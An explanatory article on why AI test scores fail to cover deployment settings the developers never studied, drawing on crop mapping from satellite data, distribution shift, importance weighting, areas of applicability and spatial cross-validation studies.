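# Evaluation coverage gaps when AI is deployed in settings its developers never studied: the record from agronomy and remote sensing

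## What a test covers and what changes with place

A coverage gap in an AI system's evaluation is a deployment setting that is absent or rare in its developers' test data. A deployment setting is the combination of place, season, population, language and task in which people use the system. Developers mostly test on data they already have, and users then apply the system in districts, years and trades that those data do not include. The test provides no direct evidence of how well the system works there.

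Agronomists and specialists in remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from satellites and aircraft, have recorded this problem since the 1970s. Their record is useful for AI in general because claims about land can be checked on site. If a model trained in Kansas labels a field in another country as wheat, someone can go there before the harvest and see what is growing. The answers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models released by one developer for many tasks and users, are rarely this easy to check, because the right answer to a legal or medical question may be disputed or may become clear only years later.

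### How a model learns to name a crop

A satellite measures how much sunlight the ground reflects in separate bands of colour, some of them invisible to the eye. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, records 13 bands in pixels 10 to 60 metres wide and returns to each spot about every five days. Green leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts often combine the two bands into a greenness index, NDVI:

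NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A dense canopy that reflects 45% of the near-infrared light and 5% of the red has an NDVI of 0.8. Bare soil has a much lower value. Over a season, the index rises as the leaves spread and falls as the crop ripens. Each crop has its own seasonal curve because crops differ in phenology, the timing of their growth stages. Zhang, Kerner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote sensing for crop mapping* that these seasonal patterns allow a classifier to tell crops apart.

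Tong and Wang (2025) describe a typical way to prepare the data in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*. They keep ten Sentinel-2 bands, take the median reading in each five-day period, and fill the gaps left by clouds by interpolating between clear dates. Each pixel becomes a grid of numbers with ten rows, one for each band, and a column for every five-day period. Each grid is paired with a crop name. During training, a program compares the model's guess with that name, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over many samples. The trained model can then name the crop in unlabelled pixels to produce a map.

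Some developers start from a geospatial foundation model, a large model that has learned general patterns from unlabelled satellite archives. Prithvi, built by NASA and IBM, is one of the most widely used. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a released version that takes images from three dates and sorts each pixel into one of 13 classes. Its developers adapted it to crops with about 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States. The classes include corn, soybeans, cotton and sorghum but not rice, so the most accurate label the model can give a rice paddy in any country is "other".

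The crop names come from reference data, which are labels that the tester takes as true. In the United States, these labels come largely from farmers' reports to the Department of Agriculture, and in Canada they come partly from crop insurers' files. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report, researchers have photographed fields from cars and motorcycle helmets or gathered pictures from an app that farmers use to diagnose plant disease. Many organisations cannot afford to send people to the fields, which is one reason labels are scarce in much of the world.

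Tests conventionally treat labels as true, though labels are sometimes unreliable. According to *SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Swiss crop data for testing models, Swiss farmers declare their intended main crop by 1 June. They may not decide until harvest whether maize will be grain or silage for cattle, so the declaration can be wrong by autumn. The origin of a label can also be unclear. *Two Shifts for Crop Mapping* (Kluger, Wang and Lobell, 2021) describes the French parcel register as the product of field surveys, while Tong and Wang list it as farmer-reported. Many researchers also score new models against the US Cropland Data Layer, a national crop map produced by a classifier. A high score against it means agreement with another model, whose mistakes the new one may share.

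### What a held-out test measures

Before training, developers set part of the labelled data aside. In *Phenology Alignment Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided the samples from each of three Chinese farming areas in the common way: 70% for training, 15% for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 15% for the final test. The samples in a final test like this, called a held-out test, are new to the model, but they usually come from the same collection as the training data, and so from the same district, year and labellers.

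The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy can overstate how well a model performs when one crop dominates the test. If a test has 95 wheat fields and 5 barley fields, a model that labels every field "wheat" is 95% accurate without identifying any barley.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each crop, precision is the share of the model's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the real fields that it finds. F1 combines them:

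F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the crops. In the example, wheat has an F1 of about 0.97 and barley an F1 of 0, so macro-F1 is about 0.49. The difference matters in practice because the most common class in the Swiss data outnumbers the rarest by more than 180,000 to 1. One weakness of macro-F1 is that it still depends on how common each class is in the test, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) attributes to precision. A model can therefore have the same error rates for each crop in two regions but different macro-F1 scores.

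For quantities such as yield, agronomists often report R². It compares the model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who always answers with the average yield of the test fields:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared model errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

On this definition, R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average yield, and negative for a model that does worse. The denominator depends on how much yields vary among the test fields, so errors of the same size give a lower R² in a district where yields are similar than in one where they vary widely.

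### What changes when the model moves

Crop calendars differ from place to place. Farmers south of the equator plant about half a year apart from those in the north, and Tong and Wang shift their image window by six months to allow for this. Smaller differences are harder to correct. A crop may emerge earlier or later, and it may grow faster or slower, which stretches or squeezes its whole growth curve. Corn and soybeans in central Iowa emerge within a fairly short period, but the dates are much more scattered on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the US east coast. Some land also grows different crops within the same year, so one crop name per field per year cannot describe it. In Campo Verde, in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, soybean was the main crop from October 2015 to February 2016, and cotton and maize then replaced it, according to *Learning crop type mapping from regional label proportions*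 (2022).

Field size limits what a satellite can record. Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) report in *Fields of the Planet* that farms smaller than two hectares make up about 84% of the world's farms. When they drew known field boundaries on a grid of 10-metre pixels, only 7.5% of fields under half a hectare stayed separate from their neighbours, compared with 88% on a 3-metre grid. This loss occurs before any model processes an image. Fields in the Indian state of Telangana average 0.16 hectares, according to *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025). A square field of that size, 40 metres on each side, fills 16 pixels if it lines up perfectly with the 10-metre grid, and 12 of those lie on its edge. With any other alignment, the edge pixels mix its signal with that of the neighbouring land.

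Some farmers grow two crops together in one field, a practice called intercropping. A map of the Jos Plateau in Nigeria has a class for intercropping, separate from its classes for maize and potato. A model whose classes are all single crops cannot label an intercropped field correctly.

Other differences alter the signal of a single crop. Some varieties mature sooner than others. Soil shows through a thin canopy and changes the light that reaches the satellite, and heavier fertiliser use can raise the peak of the greenness curve. Wang and colleagues studied winter wheat and rape on three Chinese plains and found that each crop's average curve differed from plain to plain. The air and the instrument also affect the signal. An image can pass a cloud limit for the whole scene while haze covers the patch under study. In Corley and colleagues' collection, the share of image patches that met a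 strict clarity standard ranged from 48% in Portugal to over 99% in Brazil and Croatia.

Finally, the list of classes changes from place to place. More than sixty regional crop maps exist, and their classes are largely incompatible. Even the definition of "cropland" varies. The global map FROM-GLC counts greenhouses as cropland, while WorldCover, another global map, excludes them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

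A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Let the input x be a pixel's signal over the season, and the correct answer y be the crop. Statisticians describe a setting with four probabilities: p(x), how often each signal occurs; p(y), how often each crop occurs; p(y | x), the chance of each crop given the signal; and p(x | y), the chance of each signal given the crop. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes the kinds of shift by which of these probabilities change and which stay the same.

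In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose farmers in the training region sowed nearly all their wheat in October, and farmers in the new region sow in November. A late curve still indicates wheat, but the model was trained on few late curves and may handle them badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

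A change in class frequencies, also called label shift or prior probability shift, alters p(y) and leaves p(x | y) unchanged. Kluger and colleagues illustrate it with wheat and barley, which can look alike. If one field in ten of each crop produces the same ambiguous curve, then in a region with 80 wheat fields and 20 barley fields, 8 wheat fields and 2 barley fields show it, and "wheat" is the sensible guess. If the region has 20 wheat fields and 80 barley fields instead, the same guess is wrong four times out of five, although neither crop looks any different. Wheat's share also differed fourfold in the labelled pixels that Wang and colleagues collected, from 54.6% on the Chengdu Plain to 13.6% on the Wuhu Plain. If regional crop statistics exist, an analyst can correct for the change by multiplying the model's probability for each crop by the ratio of its new share to its old one. The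 correction fails for a crop that was missing from the training data, because its old share is zero. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) treats such missing classes as a separate problem, semantic shift, and simulates it by training on nine of ten types of land cover and testing on the tenth.

Concept shift means that the same input has a different correct label in the new setting, either because the label's definition has changed or because a different class now produces the same signal. For example, a greenhouse counts as cropland under one map's rules but not under another's. *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data* (2021) describes the second cause, in which a class in the new region may produce the signals that a different class produced in the old one. Late planting, which was harmless in the wheat example, becomes concept shift if it gives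 maize the curve that soybeans had in the training region.

Moving to a new place seldom causes only one kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised pure covariate shift and pure label shift as insufficient for common tasks, and a new farming district may well combine later planting, more barley and a different list of crops. The distinction still matters for detection. An analyst can often detect covariate shift without new labels by comparing the new images with the old ones, but concept shift may leave no trace in the images. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case in which every cat is redefined as a dog while the pictures stay the same. Detecting that change requires new labels, which on farmland means visiting the field.

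### Coverage gaps and other faults

A coverage gap is a lack of evidence about how a model performs in some setting, though the model may still perform well there. Adding a region to the training data does not close the gap unless someone also tests the model there. A gap can also arise without deployment in a distant country. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the students from the patients almost perfectly by age and diet alone. The data included no healthy older men, although the test would constantly be used on them.

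Reasonable choices in preparing data can also leave gaps in test coverage. Wang and colleagues avoided labelling field edges and mixed pixels to keep their samples pure. For a similar reason, Tong and Wang trimmed 30 metres from the edges of mapped crop areas, which removes any isolated field less than 60 metres wide. *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared four European areas using only the seven classes common to all four, which excluded crops particular to one area. Lauber and colleagues object to tests that include only known cropland, because a model can then label forests as crops without lowering its score.

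Three other faults can also produce a misleading score, and each needs a different remedy:

- With a wrong metric, the relevant cases are in the test but the score rewards the wrong thing. Corley and colleagues point out that a model can merge neighbouring fields and still overlap well with the true farmed area. An agency that checks subsidies field by field could not use the result.
- Leaked test data are test cases, or near copies of them, that the model met in training. If pixels from one field fall on both sides of the split, the model can score well by remembering the field.
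- Ordinary overfitting occurs when a model learns accidents of its training samples. A clean held-out test exposes it, because the score drops on new samples from the same collection. A model with a coverage gap can pass that test without difficulty.

### When a failure counts as caught before harm

A failure counts here as caught before harm only if someone detected it before anyone relied on the output, and the finding changed a decision, whether by leading to a repair, a restriction on use or a refusal to release. Reliance includes paying a claim, planning food aid or publishing an official crop estimate.

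The second condition excludes a drought insurance policy in Malawi, because the model's error was discovered after the government had bought the insurance and the rains had failed. The third excludes much published research. A paper may report that a crop model fails abroad before anyone there has used it, but the case does not count if the developers then release the same model with the same instructions.

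## What a test score can and cannot say about an untested place

A test score averages performance across settings, weighting each by its share of the test data, while average performance in use weights each setting by how often it occurs there. If most of a developer's test fields come from one kind of farm, the score mostly reflects performance on that kind of farm.

### The weighted average

Let e be the model's error rate in a setting, p the setting's share of the test and q its share in use. Adding over all settings (the sign Σ) gives:

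test error = Σ p × e

error in use = Σ q × e

Suppose a developer tests a crop classifier in three settings, and an agency then uses it in a country that also has a fourth.

| Setting | Share of test | Share in use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plains fields | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Irrigated fields | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Hill smallholdings | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| A setting never tested | 0% | 20% | unknown |

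The test error is 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 7.5%, so the developer correctly reports an accuracy of 92.5%. In use, the three tested settings contribute 0.20 × 5% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.40 × 40% = 19 percentage points of error. The untested fourth setting adds nothing if the model labels every field there correctly, and 20 points if it labels every field wrong. Accuracy in use is therefore between 61% and 81%.

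Part of the fall from 92.5% comes from the larger share of hill farms, and anyone who knows the shares in use can correct for that by reweighting the test results. The 20-point range is as wide as the untested setting's share in use. Reweighting cannot narrow it, because the test contains no fields from that setting. Adding a million plains fields to the test would not narrow it either.

Two models with the same score can also have different error rates in use. A second model with error rates of 7%, 8% and 14% in the three tested settings would have the same reported accuracy of 92.5%. In use, those settings would contribute 8.6 points of error, compared with 19 for the first model. A buyer who saw only the two scores would have no reason to prefer the second model.

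This arithmetic is reliable only if the error rate within each setting is the same in the test and in use. Hill farms in the new country may grow different crops than the tested ones, or plant at different times. In that case, "hill smallholdings" covers two settings, and the developer has tested only one.

### Importance weighting

The same correction works when settings do not fall into neat categories. Let x be a field's signal over the season, and let L(x) be the model's average error on fields with that signal. Then:

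error in use = Σ p_use(x) × L(x)

= Σ p_test(x) × [p_use(x) / p_test(x)] × L(x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by p_test(x), the frequency of the signal in the test. The result is the test error with each test case weighted by w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x). Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces its use for covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

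Nobody knows the frequency of every possible satellite signal, so analysts estimate the ratio. One way is to train a second classifier to distinguish test images from images of the new region, which requires no crop labels. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the new region, that image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The derivation holds under two conditions, which Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) state in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. First, every input that occurs in use must also be possible in the test (overlap). Otherwise p_test(x) is zero and the weight is undefined, as in the fourth setting above. Second, there must be no concept shift, meaning that a signal must indicate the same crop in use as in the test, because L(x) depends on which crop the signal actually indicates.

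In the example, an analyst can apply the method to the three tested settings, which make up 80% of fields in use. Within that 80%, their shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. Dividing these by the test shares gives weights of about 0.31 for plains fields, 1.67 for irrigated fields and 10 for hill fields. The weighted error is 23.75%, so the accuracy is about 76%. Quoting 76% for the whole country would assume, without evidence, that the model does as well in the fourth setting as on average in the other three.

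### How much evidence remains after weighting

Suppose a test has 1,000 fields, 50 in the hills and the rest on the plains, and the results are weighted so that the hill fields count for half of the score. One extra mistake on a hill field then raises the estimated error by one percentage point, while one on a plains field raises it by about 0.05 points.

Survey statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise estimate. Kish published the usual formula in 1965:

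n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Von Davier (2026) derives Kish's formula in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation* from the variance of a weighted mean. If the observations are independent and all have the same variance σ², the weighted mean has variance σ² × Σ w² / (Σ w)². A plain mean of n observations has variance σ² / n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

For the 1,000 test fields, the effective sample size, n_eff, is about 182. Weighting usually reduces it less in household surveys. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook, describes a survey that takes 1,000 interviews in each of two regions, although one region has 80% of the population. The effective sample size for the 2,000 interviews is 1,471. The weights differ by a factor of 4 in that survey and by a factor of 32 in the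 crop example.

The formula is a rough guide. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to consider it even a reasonable approximation for importance sampling. The crop example breaks the equal-variance assumption because results vary more on hill fields, where the model fails 40% of the time, than on plains fields. The hill fields also have the largest weights. A direct calculation gives an effective sample size of about 146 fields. Weighting increases the 95% margin of error from about 1.6 percentage points to about 7.

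A larger test with the same mix of fields raises the effective number but leaves the effective share at about 18%. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that describing each field with more features, such as slope or soil type, can never raise the effective share that a large sample approaches, because each new feature is another way the two populations can differ. A more detailed description makes it more plausible that a given signal indicates the same crop in both places, but it leaves fewer test fields that resemble the new ones. *Stratified Learning* (2021) likewise reports that the variance of weighted error estimates may increase sharply with the number of features.

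Analysts sometimes soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes this exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. With a power of one half, the 1,000 fields would have an effective sample size of about 638 by Kish's formula, but the estimated error would be 13%, compared with 23.75% under full weighting.

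### Why unlabelled images are not enough

An agency that adopts a crop model usually has many images of its own region but few labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the agency could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new region even if it knew everything about the labelled data from the old region and the exact frequency of every input in the new one. It would also need an assumption about the shift between regions that determines p(y | x), the chance of each crop given the signal, in the new region.

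For example, a training region might have 100 fields of wheat and 100 of barley. All the wheat and half the barley turn green early, and the rest of the barley turns green late. A model that labels early fields "wheat" and late fields "barley" gets 50 of the 200 fields wrong, an error rate of 25%. In images of the new region, 60% of the fields turn green early and 40% turn green late.

Under covariate shift, one early field in three is still barley, so the model mislabels 20 of the 60 early fields and its error rate falls to 20%. Under label shift, half of all barley fields still turn green late, so the 40 late fields are half of 80 barley fields. The model mislabels the other 40, which turn green early, and its error rate rises to 40%. The images are identical in both cases, so only visiting some of the early fields could show which error rate is right.

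Importance weighting assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same in the new setting. A change in that relationship is called concept shift. For *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on census, taxi and traffic-accident records from one place or period and tested them on records from another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 comparisons, and concept shift explained most of the loss in at least 80% of them.

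Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. Their model for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When they added a census variable on the ability to speak English, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. The original model had no measure of English ability, which mattered more for predicting income in Puerto Rico than in California.

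*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives a reason to expect less concept shift in computer vision, which is that people usually create the labels by looking at the image. This may not hold for crop maps. Their labels often come from farmers, insurers and surveyors, who know what is growing in a field even when its pixels do not distinguish one crop from another. In this respect, crop maps may be more like census tables than labelled photographs.

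### The area of applicability

Overlap is easier to check than concept shift because it concerns only the inputs. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to draw the area of applicability, the part of a map where inputs resemble the training data closely enough for the measured accuracy to be expected to hold. Their method has five steps:

1. Scale each predictor (input variable) by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Days and greenness values then have a common scale.
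2. Multiply each scaled predictor by its importance in the trained model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point. This is a distance between predictor values, so two fields on different continents can be close. It equals the square root of the summed squared differences.
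4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index. It is 0 for an exact match and above 1 if the nearest training point is farther away than the average pair are from each other.
5. Compare the index with a threshold taken from the training data.

Suppose a model uses two predictors, peak greenness and the day of the peak, and the day has twice the importance. In the training data, peak greenness averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the day of the peak averages 150 with a standard deviation of 10. A new field peaks at 0.6 on day 175, so its scaled values are −1 and 2.5, or −1 and 5 after weighting. The nearest training field peaked at 0.7 on day 165, which gives weighted values of 0 and 3. The distance between the two fields is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. If the average distance between training fields is 2.8, the index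 is 2.24/2.8, or 0.80.

To set the threshold, the analyst calculates the same index for every training point, but measures the distance to the nearest training point in a different fold (one of the parts into which cross-validation divides the data). The threshold is the largest of these values that is not an outlier. A value is an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. If the middle half runs from 0.20 to 0.30, the threshold can be at most 0.45, so the field with an index of 0.80 falls outside the area. The exact boundary is a convention, and Meyer and Pebesma (2020) had used the 95th percentile instead in a preprint with the same title.

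"Predicting into unknown space?" (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) tested a method for finding a model's area of applicability, the places similar enough to its training data for its cross-validation error to apply. The test used 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, in which a formula based on climate data supplied the true value at every location. Inside the area of applicability, the model's error matched the cross-validation error on average, and outside it the error was much larger. In one task with 50 training points and true values between 0 and 1, the root mean square error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. The method's index of dissimilarity to the training data was high in the Alps and on Norway's west coast, where the climate was unlike anything in that data.

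Specialists dispute how to choose folds, and the choice changes both the reported error and the area to which it applies. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.019, but most of Europe fell outside the area, because nearly every training point had a close neighbour in another fold and the threshold was very low. Holding out whole clusters raised the error to 0.036 and made the area much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046.

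The index is better at marking the boundary of the area of applicability than at predicting the size of an error. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate local error within the area, the estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 across the simulations. The index also depends on the single nearest training point, so one isolated training field can bring similar land inside the area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts the training points within the threshold distance. Meyer notes in the tutorial *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models* that analysts can calculate the area without the trained model by giving all predictors equal importance. They still need the training data, which an outside buyer may not have.

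The index is calculated without the correct answer for the new location, so it cannot detect concept shift. If a soybean field in the new region has exactly the same signal as a maize field in the training data, its index is 0, so it lies inside the area of applicability even though the model labels it "maize". The simulations could not expose this weakness because a single formula generated the true values across all of Europe. Meyer and Pebesma call the area a precondition for reliable predictions and warn that it should "in no way be regarded as a guarantee". The model may also happen to be right at a location outside the area.

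### Why a model's confidence is no substitute

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, low probabilities can show where it fails. Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on their original data are seldom calibrated in a new setting. Researchers have found that crop models moved between regions can be overconfident.

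In the wheat and barley example, two-thirds of early fields in the training region were wheat, so a calibrated model labels every early field "wheat" with 67% confidence. It gives the same 67% in the new region, because its confidence depends only on the image. If label shift has occurred, only a third of the early fields there are wheat.

Disagreement between models has a similar weakness. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and analysts often use the spread of those predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Beyond the range of the training data, however, each tree keeps predicting the value it learned at the edge of that range, so the spread may not grow with distance from the data. In Meyer and Pebesma's 50-point example, the map of this spread did not match the map of true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error.

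Garg and colleagues found a better way to estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting from its confidence scores. Using labelled data from the original setting, they choose a cut-off so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy there. Their estimate for the new setting is the share of answers above the same cut-off. Across several image and text datasets, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It is useful for deciding where to look first, but their proof implies that it must fail under some shifts, and the confidence scores do not show when it has failed.

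### Measuring the failure

Unlabelled data can reveal only the gaps where the inputs differ noticeably from the training data. Measuring how often the model fails in any gap requires either labels from that setting or an assumption supported by good evidence.

An assumption about the fourth setting can narrow the range a good deal. If agronomists could show that this setting was no easier than the plains and no harder than the hills, its error rate would lie between 5% and 40%. Accuracy in use would be between 73% and 80%, instead of 61% to 81%.

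Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for an assumption of this kind in 680 studies from two projects that had repeated social-science experiments at 65 sites. Reweighting participants by age, education and similar traits did not explain the differences between sites. But the measured shift in those traits, on a standardised scale, often set an upper limit on the remaining, hidden shift. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case intervals. Jin and colleagues limit the finding to similar projects, in which every site tries to follow the same procedure, and exclude cases where the recruitment method changes. Moving a crop model to a country with other crops and smaller fields is closer to the excluded cases, so the pattern would need checking on farmland before anyone relied on it there.

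Researchers can also use local labels to find out why a model fails. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into three parts. One comes from hard but familiar inputs becoming more common, another from a changed relation between input and answer (concept shift), and the last from inputs that were rare or absent in training. To separate them, they train a classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases and give most weight to those it cannot place with confidence. Comparing the model's errors in the two settings on these shared cases isolates concept shift, but the comparison is impossible for inputs that occur in only one setting.

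The remedy depends on the cause. Reweighting the existing training data may help with hard but familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs need new examples. Concept shift may require adding a missing variable or collecting new local labels.

Visiting a modest number of fields can replace the 20-point range with a measurement. Suppose the agency visits 100 randomly chosen fields in the fourth setting and finds that the model is wrong on 30. The setting then contributes about 6 points of error, with a 95% margin of roughly 1.8 points either way, and estimated accuracy in use is 75%. The largest remaining uncertainty would come from hill fields, which make up 40% of fields in use. The test included only 50 of them, which leaves a margin of about 5.4 points in the overall figure, so the agency should survey more hill fields next.

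## Studies comparing ways to split and weight test data

Most map-makers cannot afford to visit new fields, so they estimate accuracy from the labels they already have, usually by cross-validation. An analyst divides the labelled data into parts called folds, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been tested on. Random cross-validation assigns points to folds at random, while spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks or clusters of land. The two can give very different scores for the same model and data, and researchers disagree about which is closer to the finished map's true accuracy.

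### How much the split changes the score

Two widely used carbon maps of the tropics show opposite regional patterns of forest biomass in central Africa, although their makers reported good test results for both. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the tests were at fault. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees from logging concessions in five countries, combined the plots into squares 1 km wide, and kept 28,225 of them. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 variables describing satellite reflectance, climate, terrain and soil.

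With ten random folds, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass. The team then grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes. A forecaster who always answered with the training average would have had an error of 82 tonnes, so the model removed only about 11% of that forecaster's squared error. (R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, a more lenient measure than the R² defined earlier.)

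Ploton and colleagues also tested how R² depended on distance from the training data by deleting all training squares within a chosen radius of each test square. R² was about 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km. They skipped test squares whose climate or reflectance fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar inputs probably do not explain the drop.

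A model given only latitude and longitude performed about as well as the original at every distance. The 36 variables could also predict a square's location to within about 25 km. The original model could therefore have used them to identify a square's approximate location and predict biomass similar to that of its neighbours, without learning any general relation between reflectance and biomass. The team found a similar pattern in the data behind a published global map of nematodes, which are small soil worms. The published model used 73 predictors and had a reported R² of 0.86, while coordinates alone gave 0.80.

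Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) also re-examined global environmental maps. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report the scores from that study in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. For nematode abundance, R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial folds. For specific leaf area (a leaf's area relative to its dry weight), R² was 0.62 with random folds and 0.30 with spatial folds. The random-fold score for nematodes was already far below the published 0.86, so something besides the type of split also affected it. Ludwig and colleagues found that models using only the predictors useful for new places transferred better, but concluded that reliable global maps without gaps were still not possible.

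These results show that the score depends heavily on how the data are split. They don't show which score is right for a whole map, because nobody had measured the biomass or the worms everywhere. A model may predict a square 2 km from an inventory plot about as well as the random folds suggest, and one 100 km away much worse. The map's accuracy depends on how many of its squares are close to plots and how many are far away.

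### The dispute over spatial blocks

Roberts and colleagues had recommended spatial blocks in a 2017 paper on cross-validation. They reasoned, as Ploton and colleagues do, that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a test point beside a training point nearly duplicates it. A fair test should keep the two far enough apart to be independent.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the requirement that test sites be far from training sites. They argue that a map also covers land close to the training sites, and that its accuracy there counts too. If analysts draw test sites at random from the whole map, near and distant places enter the test in proportion to their area. The average squared error at those sites is then an unbiased estimate of the map's mean squared error, even if some of them lie next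 to training sites. In this argument, independence comes from the random draw, not from distance.

To test the methods, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km part of the Amazon basin as the truth. For each of three layouts, they drew 500 training samples, each containing 500 map squares. The layouts were a regular grid, a random scatter and tight clusters. They trained a random forest on each sample, calculated its error over the whole map, and compared that error with the methods' estimates.

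A separate random test sample gave unbiased estimates for every sampling layout. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and scattered layouts but too optimistic for the clustered one. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic for all three, especially the one that deleted training data within 350 km of each test point. Wadoux and colleagues attribute this pessimism to holding out large areas of land, which makes the test points more independent but also removes whole environments from the training data. The test therefore measures a weaker model in conditions unusually different from those it was trained on.

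Some of the same researchers then tested more severely clustered layouts in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). They used maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe and five layouts of about 5,000 points. One of their methods kept random folds but gave more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas. It was less biased than block cross-validation for moderately clustered samples.

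The fifth layout copied the arrangement of Ploton's plots in central Africa, with dense patches of data and wide gaps between them. On this layout, blocks gave the estimates closest to the true error, though they slightly understated it for biomass. The other methods mostly understated the error by a wide margin. Ploton and colleagues therefore had good reason to distrust their random-fold score, but their remedy does not work for data that cover a map evenly. De Bruin and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance how large the blocks should be to reproduce the errors in the gaps.

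### Matching the distances met in use

A third group starts from the map that the model has to fill in. If most places on it lie 20 km from the nearest label, the test should also put most test points about 20 km from the nearest training point. Milà and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as nearest-neighbour distance matching, in a version that trained one model per label and was too slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, in *kNNDM*, adapted it to a small number of folds. The procedure has six steps:

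1. Lay a grid of points over the map and measure the distance from each one to the nearest labelled point. These are the distances met in use.
2. Measure the distance from each labelled point to its nearest labelled neighbour. If a statistical test does not find these distances to be shorter than those in step 1, the labels are not clustered, and random folds are suitable.
3. If the labels are clustered, group them by location, trying up to 100 different numbers of groups.
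4. Merge each set of groups into the required number of folds, putting neighbouring groups into different folds.
5. For each candidate split, measure the distance from every labelled point to the nearest labelled point in another fold. These are the distances met in the test.
6. Keep the candidate whose test distances best match the distances in use.

The measure of mismatch is the Wasserstein statistic:

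W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr

G(r) is the share of points that have a training point within distance r, so W is the area between two curves. For two equally long lists of distances, W is the average absolute difference after sorting both. Suppose three places on a map lie 10, 20 and 30 km from the nearest label. Random folds that give test distances of 1, 2 and 3 km have a W of 18 km, and blocks that give 40, 60 and 80 km have a W of 40 km. A split that gives 9, 21 and 31 km has the lowest W, 1 km, so the procedure would choose it.

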